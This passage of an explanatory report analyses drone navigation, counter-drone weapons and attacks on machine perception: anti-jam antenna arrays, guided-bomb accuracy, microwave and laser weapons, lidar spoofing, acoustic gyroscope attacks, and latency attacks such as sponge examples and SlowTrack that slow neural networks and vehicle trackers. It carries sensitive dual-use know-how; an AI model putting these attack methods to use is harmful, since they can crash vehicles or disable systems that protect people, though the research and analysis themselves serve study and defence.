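Two elements half a wavelength apart (about 9.5 cm for GPS) are enough to show how. A wave from an angle θ off the vertical, in line with the elements, reaches one of them slightly later than the other, with a phase lag of φ = π sin θ. The processor corrects for the jammer's lag and subtracts one element's signal from the other's, which removes the jammer. A satellite signal survives with this amplitude, where a single element would give 1:

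A = 2 |sin((φₛ − φⱼ) / 2)|

Here φₛ is the satellite's lag and φⱼ is the jammer's. If the jammer is on the horizon and the satellite is directly overhead, the lags are π and 0, so A = 2 and the satellite's signal stays strong. A satellite low in the sky behind the jammer has almost the same lag as the jammer, so its signal is lost too.

Real antennas don't cancel the jamming signal completely, but 40 dB of cancellation would cut the jammer's advantage from 23,000-fold to about 2.3-fold, which an ordinary receiver can easily tolerate.

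Jamming from many directions defeats the antenna. An array of N elements can cancel at most N − 1 independent jammers, so in principle four well-separated jammers can overcome a four-element antenna, while overcoming a 16-element antenna takes 16. Russia has therefore kept adding elements. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russia's Kometa antennas went from four elements to eight by March 2024 and 12 by April 2025, and that 16-element versions are now in mass production.

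### Guided bombs that got more accurate

The most useful public data on these antennas come from old high-explosive bombs that Russia fits with wings and a satellite-navigation kit and drops along the front in large numbers. The bombs carry the same kind of antenna as the Geran-5, though they are not ML-enabled systems.

In *У 2026 році російські КАБи суттєво збільшили точність ударів*, a study for the Ukrainian data-journalism outlet Texty.org.ua, Drozdova (2026) used satellite photographs to compare craters on the front near Selydove in 2025 with craters in the Huliaipole sector in 2026. Russian forces bomb the treelines where Ukrainian troops shelter, so a crater in an open field is probably a miss.

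Fields covered about 69 per cent of the area near Selydove. If the bombs had fallen at random, about 218 of the 704 craters would have been outside the fields, but 285 were, or 1.3 times as many. In the Huliaipole area, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5 between May and July 2026.

Drozdova attributes this to the bombs' antennas. Russian bombs once had four-element antennas, and many now have a 16-element antenna, or two of them in one unit. According to 24 Канал's account of the study, jamming such a pair takes interference from at least 32 directions, which Ukraine cannot provide along the whole front. That number fits the N − 1 rule if the two antennas work as a single array, but 16 directions might be enough if they work separately.

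The measure is rough, and the study acknowledges that the Russians' target coordinates were unknown. The two years' ratios are also not directly comparable. Near Selydove the ratio could not have exceeded 1/0.31, or about 3.2, even if every bomb had landed outside the fields, so fields must have covered more of the land near Huliaipole, where the ratio was 3.5.

A simple model puts them on the same scale. Suppose that a share a of the bombs lands outside the fields because of good aim and the rest fall at random. If p is the share of land that is not field and r is the measured ratio, then:

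a = p(r − 1) / (1 − p)

For Selydove this gives 14 per cent. The 2026 ratios of 2 and 3.5 give 25 and 63 per cent if a fifth of the Huliaipole area was not field, and 11 and 28 per cent if a tenth was not. The best result of 2026 is therefore a large improvement under either assumption, but the worst might not be an improvement.

The antennas are a plausible cause, but Russia already had eight- and 12-element versions before the Selydove photograph of June 2025, so the comparison is not simply between four elements and 16. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, and the researchers think Ukrainian jammers may have adapted. The bombing may also have destroyed nearly all the treelines by then, leaving fewer obvious targets.

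### Inertial navigation and its drift

An inertial unit measures the drone's acceleration and rotation and adds them up to estimate its movement. It receives no outside signal, so radio jamming cannot affect it. Its weakness is time. Any constant error b in measured acceleration grows into a position error of:

error = ½ b t²

Take an error of 0.01 m/s², a thousandth of gravity, which is plausible for a cheap sensor. After one minute the position is off by 18 metres. If satellite navigation fails 50 km from the target, a Geran-5 cruising at 450 km/h needs 400 seconds to get there and arrives with an error of 800 metres. An older propeller-driven Shahed, at about 180 km/h, would need 1,000 seconds and be off by 5 km. A faster drone is thus harder to divert by jamming even if its navigation is no better. A sensor 50 times as good would bring the 800 metres down to 16, but such sensors cost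 far more. (The calculation ignores errors in measured rotation, which make the drift worse.)

Without an outside correction, the error keeps growing. The Geran-5 has two possible sources of correction, the satellites and the camera.

### Matching the ground to a map

Susanin photographs the ground and searches for the same place in images that the crew loaded before the flight. When it finds a match, it can determine the drone's position and cancel the accumulated drift. Between checkpoints the drone relies on the inertial unit, and if a match fails it continues to the next checkpoint. Kryzhanivska compares the system to DSMAC, the scene-matching system on American Tomahawk cruise missiles.

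The classical method of matching images slides one over the other and calculates, at each position, how well the patterns of light and dark agree. A learned matcher compares features that a neural network extracts from each image. Its developers train it on pictures of the same places in different seasons and light, so that it can match a snow-covered road to the same road in summer. Kryzhanivska does not specify which method Susanin uses.

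Fog, heavy rain and darkness can defeat either kind, and can also defeat terminal guidance. Open water, steppe and snowfields have too little detail to match, and floods or new buildings can make the stored images out of date. Training helps with a change of season, but not with a landmark the camera can't see. A false match is more dangerous than no match, because the drone corrects its position to the wrong place. Rows of similar apartment blocks would be an obvious cause of false matches.

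Radio jamming cannot stop the camera from working, but it can make the matching harder, because satellite navigation normally narrows the area Susanin has to search. With a drift of up to 800 metres in any direction, Susanin has to search a square of about 2.6 square kilometres. The square grows to 100 square kilometres with 5 km of drift and contains many more places that look alike.

Russian sources claim that Susanin is accurate to within a few metres. If it had worked that well on 2 December, the strikes would not have been random. One possible explanation is that the system works poorly at dusk and in the dark, when some of the drones arrived, as the sun sets in Kyiv shortly before 16:00 in early December. The other is that some drones hit their intended targets, and Beskrestnov's "at random" describes only the rest. Camera guidance may be improving at night. Stanovych (2026) reports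 in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* that an adviser to Ukraine's president warned in October that the country might have to switch off road lighting if camera-guided drones attacked in large numbers at night. Russia is also studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field.

### Where a jammed weapon comes down

Defenders jam a weapon to make it miss. A fail-safe design would also put the weapon into a low-danger state when it is jammed, but an armed drone over a city has no such state within reach. Even if it circles, it falls with its warhead on board when the fuel runs out. Russia, as the attacker, also chooses what the drone does when jammed, and has little reason to choose something harmless.

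The harm from a jammed weapon depends on where it lands. A soldier on the Zaporizhzhia front told Drozdova that in 2024 and 2025 people could go to sleep during a guided-bomb attack because most of the bombs fell in fields. The farmland made jamming there close to a safe failure. In Kyiv, an 800-metre error moves a drone's explosion to another street. Jamming would have to start more than 200 km away for drift alone to carry the same drone 15 km, far enough to clear a city 30 km across.

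A drone whose software picks its own target can also miss it and kill people. In July, a Russian Molniya drone heading for a petrol station crashed into a wall in Zaporizhzhia, and the wreckage killed three people, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

Jamming satellite navigation over Kyiv is probably still right, because accurate strikes on power stations in winter could harm far more people than scattered hits do. But a diverted drone still endangers the city until someone shoots it down. Beskrestnov said Ukraine makes its own jamming equipment but imports the missiles that work against Shaheds. Shooting drones down over open country does the least harm, since debris from a drone shot down over the city falls on it.

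## Microwave weapons, lasers and sound against sensors and electronics

Jamming the control link or the satellite signal does not stop a drone that navigates by camera and steers itself to its target. Defenders can still shoot down such a drone or attack its circuits and sensors.

### How a microwave pulse stops a drone

A high-power microwave weapon sends short, very strong radio pulses from a directional antenna. A jammer has to transmit on a frequency that the drone receives, but a microwave weapon forces energy into the drone's wiring whether or not the drone is receiving. According to *Failure Mechanism of pHEMT in Navigation LNA under UWB EMP* (2022), the energy enters through antennas, sensors and gaps in the casing. It then induces a high voltage or a large current in the circuits, causing the system to fail or suffer permanent heat damage.

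The effect on a circuit depends on how much energy gets into it. Anadolu Ajansı's *ASELSAN'ın EJDERHA sistemi 51 dronu saniyeler içinde etkisiz hale getirdi* lists four levels of effect for a Turkish weapon, which can suppress, restart, disable or damage a circuit. A multi-rotor drone whose flight controller restarts in the air will probably hit the ground before the program is running again.

Cho, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Analysis of Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Effects on PWM Command Interpretation*, studied how interference can stop a drone's motor without burning out any components. A drone's flight controller sends each motor's speed controller a stream of electrical pulses, and the length of a pulse sets the speed. Interference on the cable shifts the moments at which a pulse seems to begin and end, so the speed controller can misread the command as one to stop, which can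 bring down a drone in flight. The researchers tested the effect on five commercial speed controllers.

*Review of Intentional Electromagnetic Interference on UAV Sensor Modules and Experimental Study* (2022) notes that high-power interference affects most electronics even when the attacker has no specific information about the target. It is too crude to change the target's data in a chosen way, so it is almost entirely an attack on availability.

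### Sixty-one drones in Indiana

The best-documented trial took place on 26 August 2025 at Camp Atterbury in Indiana, where the American company Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas weapon to officials from the United States and nine allied countries. Epirus (2025) announced that Leonidas had disabled all 61 drones flown, the last 49 of them with a single pulse. The swarm contained two types of drone. The Axios report *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025), written by the only journalists present, describes the 49 as quadcopters and confirms that they all went down at the same time.

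Leonidas's success against all 61 drones is weaker evidence than it looks, because 49 of them were similar drones in one beam, which is closer to one test than to 49. The other 12 flew in small groups: two trios from opposite directions, a pair that Leonidas shot one at a time, a single drone, and three drones at different distances. That makes seven engagements, including the swarm. A weapon that worked only 65 per cent of the time would still succeed in all seven in about one of every 20 such demonstrations.

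Epirus did not publish the range. The company said it kept within the site's range restrictions and arranged the event for people to watch, which suggests that the drones were fairly close. It also chose the targets, and its announcement does not mention shielding. The demonstration used the 2022 version of the weapon, and Epirus forecasts that the 2025 successor will more than double its range.

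Soldiers have since fired related weapons themselves. In June 2026, operators at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico aimed a US Army prototype based on Leonidas at 12 drones, and all 12 fell (Scoles, 2026, *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*). The defence secretary was visiting, so this too was a demonstration and probably didn't include the hardest targets. An Army unit had also used the weapon in the Philippines in April 2025, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command called its first test in a tropical environment. The climate matters a little because rain and humid air absorb some of the energy.

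### Britain, Turkey and the fibre-optic drone

The British Army tested a radio-wave weapon, built by a group of companies led by Thales UK, at Manorbier in Wales. *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, published by the defence ministry's procurement body, DE&S, reports that soldiers of 106 Regiment Royal Artillery brought down two swarms in a single engagement and that the weapon immobilised more than 100 drones across all the trials. It does not give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown, and it does not name the drone types. It puts the weapon's range at up to 1 km but does not give the drones' distance in the trials. Sergeant Mayers, the first British soldier to bring down drones this way, said the weapon would be a great asset "with improvements on range and power".

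Microwaves should also work against fibre-optic drones. Epirus (2026) released video of Leonidas disabling one at a US government site in December 2025. The release does not give the range, but DefenseMirror's *U.S. Firm Demos Electronic Suppression of Fiber Optic-equipped FPV Drones* (2026) reports that the company put it at several hundred metres.

In November 2026, the Turkish company Aselsan used its EJDERHA weapon to disable two cable-controlled drones at about 1,000 metres and then 51 drones at once, as Hürriyet Daily News' *ASELSAN says EJDERHA disables 51 drones at once* reports. The distance applies only to the first two. Aselsan ran the test on its own range and chose the number 51 to mark its 51st anniversary. Still, two companies with different weapons have now reported the same result against cable-guided drones, and it is physically plausible because the motors and flight controller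 at the end of the fibre are ordinary electronics.

No public report seems to describe a microwave weapon stopping an enemy drone. Aselsan's chief executive said that EJDERHA was deployed and in mass production, but did not mention combat use. *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026) reports that American soldiers stopped three drones near the Mexican border in August 2026 with a laser. The US Army was also testing a microwave weapon of its own design, the Honey Badger, that summer.

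A one-year pilot at US bases may provide better evidence. *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Pentagon picked three lasers and Leonidas, and that service members will operate them and record their performance, cost and upkeep. FW-MAG's *AUSA2026* (2026) adds that the companies face a "shoot-off" in December.

The cost of these weapons needs testing as much as their reliability. The UK government's *British soldiers successfully test drone killer radiowave weapon for first time* gives the cost of a shot as 10 pence. But Rozouvan (2026), in *US Army-developed HPM tested in June 2026, official says*, gives the price of two second-generation Army systems from Epirus as $43.55 million. If each system stopped 1,000 drones in its lifetime, the purchase price alone would be about $22,000 per drone. The general in charge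 of the pilot told reporters he was sceptical of judging by cost per shot alone.

### What shielding does to the range

A metal enclosure, filters on the cables and shorter wires all reduce the energy that reaches a drone's chips. Khalil, Wang and Choi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Performance Modeling of High-Power Microwave Counter-UAV Engagements*, calculated how much this matters. Their study is a mathematical model, not a test. If each pulse has a chance p of stopping the drone, and the pulses are independent, the chance after n pulses is:

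P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In one study's main example, each pulse from a weapon has at least a 40 per cent chance of making a vulnerable drone fail. At about 1,000 pulses a second, the drone is over 99 per cent likely to fail within a tenth of a second. If the drone can withstand ten times as much energy, the chance per pulse drops to 0.022 per cent. The weapon then has only about a 20 per cent chance of success after a full second, and would need 21 seconds to reach 99 per cent. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers almost 600 metres in that time.

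Even that is probably optimistic for the defender. Much of the uncertainty in p is about how the drone was built, which does not change from one pulse to the next. A drone that has survived 1,000 pulses is probably resistant to them and will probably survive the next 1,000 too.

Distance affects the result more than anything else in the model. The energy reaching a drone falls with the square of the range, so a weapon that reaches 1 km against an ordinary drone would reach about 320 metres (1 km divided by √10) against one that tolerates ten times as much energy. Shielding an ordinary drone from 99 per cent of the energy would reduce the weapon's range to 100 metres.

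Shielding adds weight to the attacker's drone, and the openings it needs for the camera and motor wires let in some of the microwave energy. Makers of cheap FPV drones may decide that shielding is not worth the trouble until microwave weapons are common at the front. None of the published accounts of these trials mentions a deliberately shielded drone, so shielding, the most important limit on the weapon, has not been publicly tested.

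A short range is a more serious problem against large, fast drones than against quadcopters. A Geran-5, a jet drone that Russia uses against Kyiv, covers 1 km in eight seconds. If a pulse disabled its electronics at that distance and a height of 500 metres, it would fall for about ten seconds and, without air resistance, travel another 1.26 km. Air resistance would shorten that distance, and a drone without guidance will usually miss a small target, but its 90 kg payload would still come down near whatever the weapon was guarding. Aselsan developed EJDERHA for mini and micro drones, and the Camp Atterbury swarm consisted of quadcopters, so these results don't show how well microwave weapons would work against Shaheds.

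### Friendly electronics in the beam

In Khalil and colleagues' main example, the beam is about 84 metres wide at a distance of 1 km. One pulse can therefore hit a whole swarm if the drones fly close together, but it also hits anything friendly within that width. The beam continues past the target, and at twice the distance it still delivers a quarter of the energy per square metre.

At Camp Atterbury, Epirus tried to show that its Leonidas microwave weapon could avoid hitting friendly drones. A spectator chose one of two drones flying near each other, and Leonidas brought it down without affecting the other. This is evidence of control, but the test involved only one pair of drones, and the distance between them is unpublished. Hitting only one drone would be harder at longer range, where the beam is wider. Ukrainian jammers already disrupt Ukrainian drones, and a microwave weapon could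 also disrupt friendly drones, with more lasting effects.

There is little evidence about the risk to passenger aircraft. In a May 2026 statement covering both lasers and microwaves, the U.S. Department of War cited a joint demonstration with the Federal Aviation Administration as proof that "the systems do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". The joint test at White Sands that Scoles described used a laser called LOCUST. A laser beam is narrow and endangers aircraft in different ways than microwaves do, so a safe laser test is weak evidence that microwave weapons are safe.

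Lasers have also been fired at the wrong targets. In February 2026, US border officers fired a LOCUST laser at an object near Fort Bliss, Texas, that may have been a party balloon. The aviation authority closed the airspace around El Paso airport because nobody had coordinated the shot. Two weeks later, the military used a laser on a drone that belonged to the border agency. Both weapons worked as designed, but the operators had misidentified their targets, which a more precise beam would not prevent.

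### Dazzling a camera

The lasers in the US pilot burn through a drone's hardware. A much weaker laser can blind the drone's camera, because the lens concentrates the light on the sensor. The pixels it hits saturate, and glare inside the lens spreads over the rest of the picture. If the camera reduces its exposure to compensate, the dark parts of the scene disappear as well.

An attacker can use light to hide objects from a detector without whiting out the whole image. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on cameras that read a picture row by row, as most digital cameras do. A flickering light brightens some rows and not others, which leaves stripes across the image. The researchers demonstrated this on seven cameras. With the most effective settings, the stripes hid up to 75 per cent of the objects that a detector would otherwise have found.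 Common measures of image quality did not reveal the attack. As a defence, the researchers made a small addition to the detector that learned to recognise the stripes. A camera that captures all its rows at once avoids the stripes, but a strong enough light still blinds it.

An optical filter can block a laser of one colour and let other colours through. But the camera's designer has to guess the laser's colour in advance, and every extra filter also removes light that the camera needs at dusk. A second, infrared camera is a better safeguard if the drone can carry one.

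A laser beside a target can dazzle the camera of a drone homing on it, because the camera is pointed at the target. But if the drone has already locked on and its software holds course when the picture vanishes, it can still use its motion sensors. Over the last 500 metres, about 18 seconds at 100 km/h, an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² would move it only 1.6 metres off course, and an error ten times as large would move it 16 metres, so it could still hit a building. A lorry driving at 36 km/h would have moved 180 metres by then, so dazzling protects moving targets much better than fixed ones.

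### Erasing lidar returns

A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to objects by timing their reflections. Small attack drones seldom carry one, but many driverless cars depend on them. Strong light can saturate a lidar, as it can a camera. More worryingly, an attacker can make selected objects disappear from the lidar's data.

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a laser attack that hides obstacles from a vehicle's lidar. The laser replaces real reflections with false ones, which the vehicle's own software then discards as invalid. In tests with a moving vehicle, the attack removed 90 per cent of the points that made up an obstacle, with a success rate of 92.7 per cent. The remaining data can look like an empty road, which makes the attack harder to notice than a dazzled camera, whose picture is obviously wrong. The car's software can guard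 against this by treating a direction with no reflections as unknown instead of clear, but the car will then brake unnecessarily more often.

Lidar makers had already begun to vary the timing of laser pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, partly to reduce interference between neighbouring cars. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidars and found that these features stopped the older removal method, but that another method got round some of them.

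In a 2025 follow-up, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Sato and colleagues moved beyond slow, controlled tests. Their equipment tracked a car driving at 60 km/h from up to 110 metres away and hid an object from it at least 96 per cent of the time, until the car was within braking distance. The attack could also defeat newer lidars that emit patterned pulses, but this was harder and required inside knowledge of the target's scan timing.

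### Sound against gyroscopes

A drone's flight controller keeps the aircraft level using rotation measurements taken by a gyroscope many times a second. Cheap gyroscopes contain a tiny vibrating structure, and rotation pushes the vibration sideways. Sound at the structure's natural frequency can do the same. The gyroscope then registers a rotation that is not happening, and the flight controller tilts the drone to correct it.

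Son, Shin and colleagues showed in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015) that sound can crash a drone by making its gyroscope resonate. They played sound at 15 kinds of gyroscope with an ordinary consumer speaker, and seven resonated. They then attacked two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes, and one crashed in all 20 trials.

The speaker was only about 10 cm from the drone, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a weapon would perform. Sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance, so producing the same effect from 10 metres away takes 100 times the pressure at the source, or 10,000 times the acoustic power. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 10 metres in about a third of a second. The attack is more plausible against a stationary machine with a loudspeaker nearby.

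Later work confirmed the weakness and found ways to reduce it. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, used sound to steer the readings of 17 out of 25 devices with motion sensors, so attackers can also use sound for an integrity attack. Foam or a sealed housing around the sensor absorbs part of the sound. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Un-Rocking Drones*, trained a neural network to recover the true rotation from the disturbed readings. Adding a second gyroscope of the same model helps very little, because it resonates at nearly the same frequency.

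### When a second sensor helps

A machine's two sensors should rely on different physics, so that an attack on one leaves the other working. For example, a laser that blinds a camera does not affect a radar. A camera and a lidar are a weaker pair because both use light and work less well in fog, although they usually operate at different wavelengths.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on how the software combines the sensors. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of blinding each of two sensors, independently. If the machine reports an obstacle when either sensor detects one, the attacker has to blind both, and succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If the machine requires both sensors to agree, blinding either one is enough, and the attacker succeeds 75 per cent of the time, which is worse than with a single sensor. However, requiring agreement reduces false alarms. If a car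 brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by causing a false detection in just one.

A microwave pulse removes the independence that this calculation assumes. A drone may carry an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a satellite receiver, but all of them feed the same flight controller through cables in the same casing, so if the pulse restarts the controller, the drone loses all three at once. Shielding the flight controller and its motion sensors separately would help more than adding another camera, because the drone can at least stay level with only those parts working. A spare flight controller in the same unshielded casing would probably fail along with the first.

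## Inputs that overload a vehicle's perception software

A latency attack stops a machine by sending it data, such as a picture or message, that takes too long to process, whereas jammers, lasers and microwave weapons use energy. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres for every second that such an attack delays its software.

### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed that a neural network can need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size. They then searched for inputs that soak up a lot of computation.

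An attacker can make a language model do more computation by increasing the number of tokens, the fragments into which the model splits text. The 16-letter word "athazagoraphobia" is split into four tokens, the same word with one typing error into seven, and a meaningless 16-character string of letters and slashes into 16. A translation model runs once for every token it writes, and each run processes all the tokens so far, so the computation grows faster than the number of tokens.

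The other way is to remove zeros. Many networks turn negative values into zeros between layers, and some specialised chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces that saving.

Sponge examples often increased language models' running time and energy use about 30-fold. The researchers also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service using only its response times as a guide, and a 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. This 6,000-fold increase is so large mainly because the starting value was tiny, but six seconds is still a long wait. In other tests, the inputs heated graphics processors until they automatically slowed down, and sometimes crashed the driver software.

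The original paper reported a weaker effect on image models, and the true effect may be weaker still. According to the survey of latency attacks by Gu and colleagues, a later study could not reproduce the original results and found at most about 3 per cent extra energy use on the image classifiers it tested. The effect is likely to be small because a classifier passes a picture of fixed size through a fixed set of layers. Only the number of zeros in the computation can vary, and ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip scattered zeros.

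The researchers' blog post on Light Blue Touchpaper, *How to jam neural networks*, named the vision systems of self-driving cars among the possible targets. Sponge examples of the original kind now look like a poor way to attack them. The post also advised engineers who build real-time systems with machine learning to pay more attention to the worst case, and that advice has held up better. In a car's vision software, the worst cases turned out to be in the ordinary code that runs after the network.

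### How phantom objects create work

The Phantom Sponges attack overloads non-maximum suppression, the step in which an object detector removes duplicate boxes by measuring how much they overlap. In the pipeline that *Phantom Sponges* (2022) describes, this step comes last, after a filter has discarded boxes with low confidence scores.

The network takes about the same time for every picture, but removing duplicate boxes takes longer when there are more of them, because n boxes make n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports that the time grows with the square of the number of boxes once that number passes a threshold. Part of the time is spent moving data between the graphics processor, which calculates the overlaps, and the main processor, which decides which boxes to drop.

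*Overload* (2023) describes another attack on this step, aimed at small onboard computers. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, the attack increases the time needed to process a single image tenfold.

Delay doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of boxes. In Groundswell, one of the attacks in the survey, the number of candidate boxes rose from 101 to about 19,000, which meant roughly 35,000 times as many pairs to compare. But the total time per picture rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, probably because a graphics processor compares many pairs at once. The attack was also easy to notice, as the detector kept only 18 per cent of the objects it had found before. A gentler version kept 64 per cent but took 24 milliseconds, within the researchers' 30-millisecond budget, so on that hardware an attacker couldn't cause a missed deadline and also keep the output looking fairly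 normal.

### Why false tracks accumulate

The detector processes each picture separately. The car's software must also identify the same pedestrian from one picture to the next, so a second program, the tracker, keeps a record called a track for every object. For each new picture, the tracker predicts where each tracked object should be, compares the predictions with the detector's new boxes, and starts a new track for any box that matches no prediction.

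The tracker does not delete a track as soon as its object disappears, because a pedestrian who walks behind a van will usually come out again. It keeps the track for a set number of pictures, R. If the detector passes on at most D boxes per picture, phantom objects can fill the tracker with up to about R × D tracks. It then has to compare all of them with D new boxes, so the work can reach:

comparisons per picture = R × D²

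*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), which shares its first author with the survey, gives a small example. Two pedestrians and their two tracks need four comparisons. If the detector can pass on up to five boxes per picture and the tracker keeps lost tracks for four pictures, phantoms can build up 20 tracks and 100 comparisons, 25 times as many, without the detector exceeding its limit. With the settings from the study's main experiment, 500 boxes and 30 pictures, the formula gives 15,000 tracks and 7.5 million comparisons.

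*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented the first attack on this weakness. The attack makes phantom objects appear in one part of the image long enough for the tracker to start tracking them, then in another part, then in the first again before the tracker deletes the old tracks. The tracker's memory helps it follow real objects that disappear and reappear, so its designers cannot simply remove that memory.

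### What SlowTrack measured

Ma and colleagues tested SlowTrack on four combinations of detector and tracker, with two sets of video and three graphics cards. On average, the attack added 453.8 times the normal duration to tracking and 28.4 times the normal duration to the whole pipeline. Under attack, one common pipeline, SORT, took 1.08 seconds per frame on a card used in self-driving cars. A car at 50 km/h travels 15 metres in that time.

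Three results from one pipeline, FairMOT, raise the average slowdown for tracking considerably. FairMOT ran between 1,573 and 2,648 times slower on one of the video sets. The average slowdown across the other 21 results is 210 times.

To see what the delay would do to a car, the team used Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator. The simulated car crashed in 76 of 80 runs, or 95 per cent, and never without an attack. Two older attacks, which had targeted detection alone, caused crashes in about 30 per cent of runs. (The paper's introduction gives SlowTrack's rate as 70 per cent, but the results for the individual pipelines average 95.)

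The crash rate has the weakest support of the three headline figures. The team measured delays separately, modelled them and added them to the driving software, rather than showing altered pictures to the simulated car. The simulations covered two traffic situations, a vehicle changing lanes and a junction with a stop sign, with ten runs for each combination of attack, pipeline and situation.

Longer measured delays also did not always lead to more crashes. The Phantom Sponges attack slowed the BoT-SORT pipeline to about 2.5 seconds per image and caused 9 crashes in 20 runs. SlowTrack slowed the ByteTrack pipeline to only about 0.6 seconds per image but caused 17 crashes in 20 runs. Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is rather large to be due to chance.

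How the car responds to a late result matters at least as much as the delay. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, many of these crashes would become standstills if the car stopped safely when its perception fell behind.

Getting the attack to the camera is another obstacle. SlowTrack changes a video's pixels directly, so the RAND study's objection that anyone with that much access can do more damage in other ways applies here too. Ma and colleagues tested both faint noise and patches of the kind that could be printed, but only digitally, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how well the attack would work in the physical world.

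Other researchers have used projectors. *SlowPerception* (2024) describes patterns projected into driving scenes and filmed by a camera, which left the tracker with 1,918 tracks and a delay of 2.5 seconds on average. *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, by Muller, Song and colleagues, describes another projector attack, DetStorm, whose longest delay was 8.1 seconds according to the survey. These results show that the patterns can still work when filmed by a camera. But a projection has to be bright enough to show up in daylight, and none of the attacks on perception in the survey's comparison had a full test on the road.

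### When a slow stage misses a deadline

SlowTrack's two averages, 453.8 and 28.4, differ so much because tracking is normally a small part of the work. The survey has a simple formula for this. Let the whole pipeline normally take time T, of which one stage takes a share f. The other stages take (1 − f)T. If an attack makes the one stage A times slower and leaves the rest alone, the new total is (1 − f)T + AfT. Dividing by T gives:

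end-to-end factor = 1 + f(A − 1)

If the deadline is D, the pipeline misses it when:

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

SlowTrack's averages give f = 28.4/453.8, or about 6 per cent. If the deadline is twice the normal time, then D/T − 1 = 1, and tracking has to take about 17 times as long as normal before the car misses the deadline. A tenfold slowdown in tracking would lengthen the whole process by only 56 per cent, so the car would still meet the deadline.

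The share varies widely between pipelines, which the average does not show. The table applies the formula to Ma and colleagues' results for one video set on one graphics card.

| Pipeline | Added tracking time (× normal) | Added total time (× normal) | Implied share f | Slowdown A that misses a deadline of 2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 225.5 | 50.9 | 23% | 5.4 |
| FairMOT | 279.5 | 38.4 | 14% | 8.3 |
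| ByteTrack | 168.7 | 9.5 | 6% | 18.8 |
| BoT-SORT | 59.1 | 25.3 | 43% | 3.3 |

BoT-SORT had the smallest slowdown in tracking but a larger total slowdown than ByteTrack, because tracking takes up such a large share of its normal running time. Ranking these pipelines by the slowdown of the attacked stage would therefore put them in badly the wrong order. These shares are probably slightly too high, because phantom boxes also slow down duplicate removal and the formula assigns all the extra time to tracking.

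The margin before the deadline matters as much as f. In the TrackShield experiments, the whole pipeline normally took about 40 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for vehicles and robots, and tracking accounted for 3.3 milliseconds of that. A roughly fourfold slowdown in tracking would therefore make the pipeline miss a 50-millisecond deadline. The SlowTrack attack slowed tracking 43-fold, from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds.

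The total time then came to about 180 milliseconds, or 4.5 times normal, compared with 10 to 16 times for the same tracker in Ma and colleagues' own tests. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 2.5 metres per picture instead of just over half a metre. This delay is much shorter than one or two seconds, but the software still misses its deadline.

The formula covers a single picture. If pictures arrive 30 times a second and each takes 180 milliseconds to process, more than five arrive while the computer works on one. The software must either skip most of them or queue them, and in a queue each picture waits longer than the one before. A similar queue can build up in a cloud service that many vehicles share.

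### Overload by radio message

Some experimental cars exchange sensor data by radio, so that one car can detect a pedestrian hidden from it by a lorry. In the most accurate systems, each car sends a compressed summary of its lidar data. The receiving car merges the summaries with its own data, and a neural network uses the result to propose boxes around possible objects.

*CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) showed that when cars share summaries of their sensor data, a compromised car can slow down another car's perception software. The compromised car changes its own summary so that the victim's network proposes many false vehicles of believable size and height, spread out so that duplicate removal cannot discard them quickly. The attacker needs no projector or printed pattern, but needs full knowledge of the victim's model and control of a car that the others trust. Because the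 victim's current summary has not arrived yet, the attacker works from the previous one and corrects for how both cars have moved since.

CP-FREEZER increased the total time per lidar frame by more than 90 times, to over 3 seconds. On the team's vehicle testbed, every attack caused a delay of more than 1.5 seconds, the threshold for success. The driving data in the main evaluation came from a simulator, with 11,464 lidar frames from groups of two to five cars, and one of the processors timed was the same model as the one in the test vehicle. The testbed result is therefore good evidence about how long such a computer needs, but weaker evidence about how an attack between moving cars would go.

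The delay is also surprisingly long for the number of boxes. With the worst-affected of four algorithms, the average number of candidate boxes rose from 47 to 1,603, which makes at most 1.3 million pairs. If comparing those took 3 seconds, each pair took more than 2 microseconds. Groundswell's 19,000 boxes made about 180 million pairs and added 26 milliseconds, so each pair took less than a ten-thousandth of that time. The hardware differed, and three-dimensional boxes that can point in any direction are harder to compare than upright rectangles in a picture. But such a large gap suggests that the research software compares boxes one at a time and that a faster program would remove most of the delay.

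Wang and colleagues note that if someone jams the radio link, the receiving car falls back on its own sensors and can still detect objects, though at shorter range. It could do the same when the shared result is late, provided that it runs its own detection in parallel and has a timer that triggers the switch.

### How well the attacks survive realistic conditions

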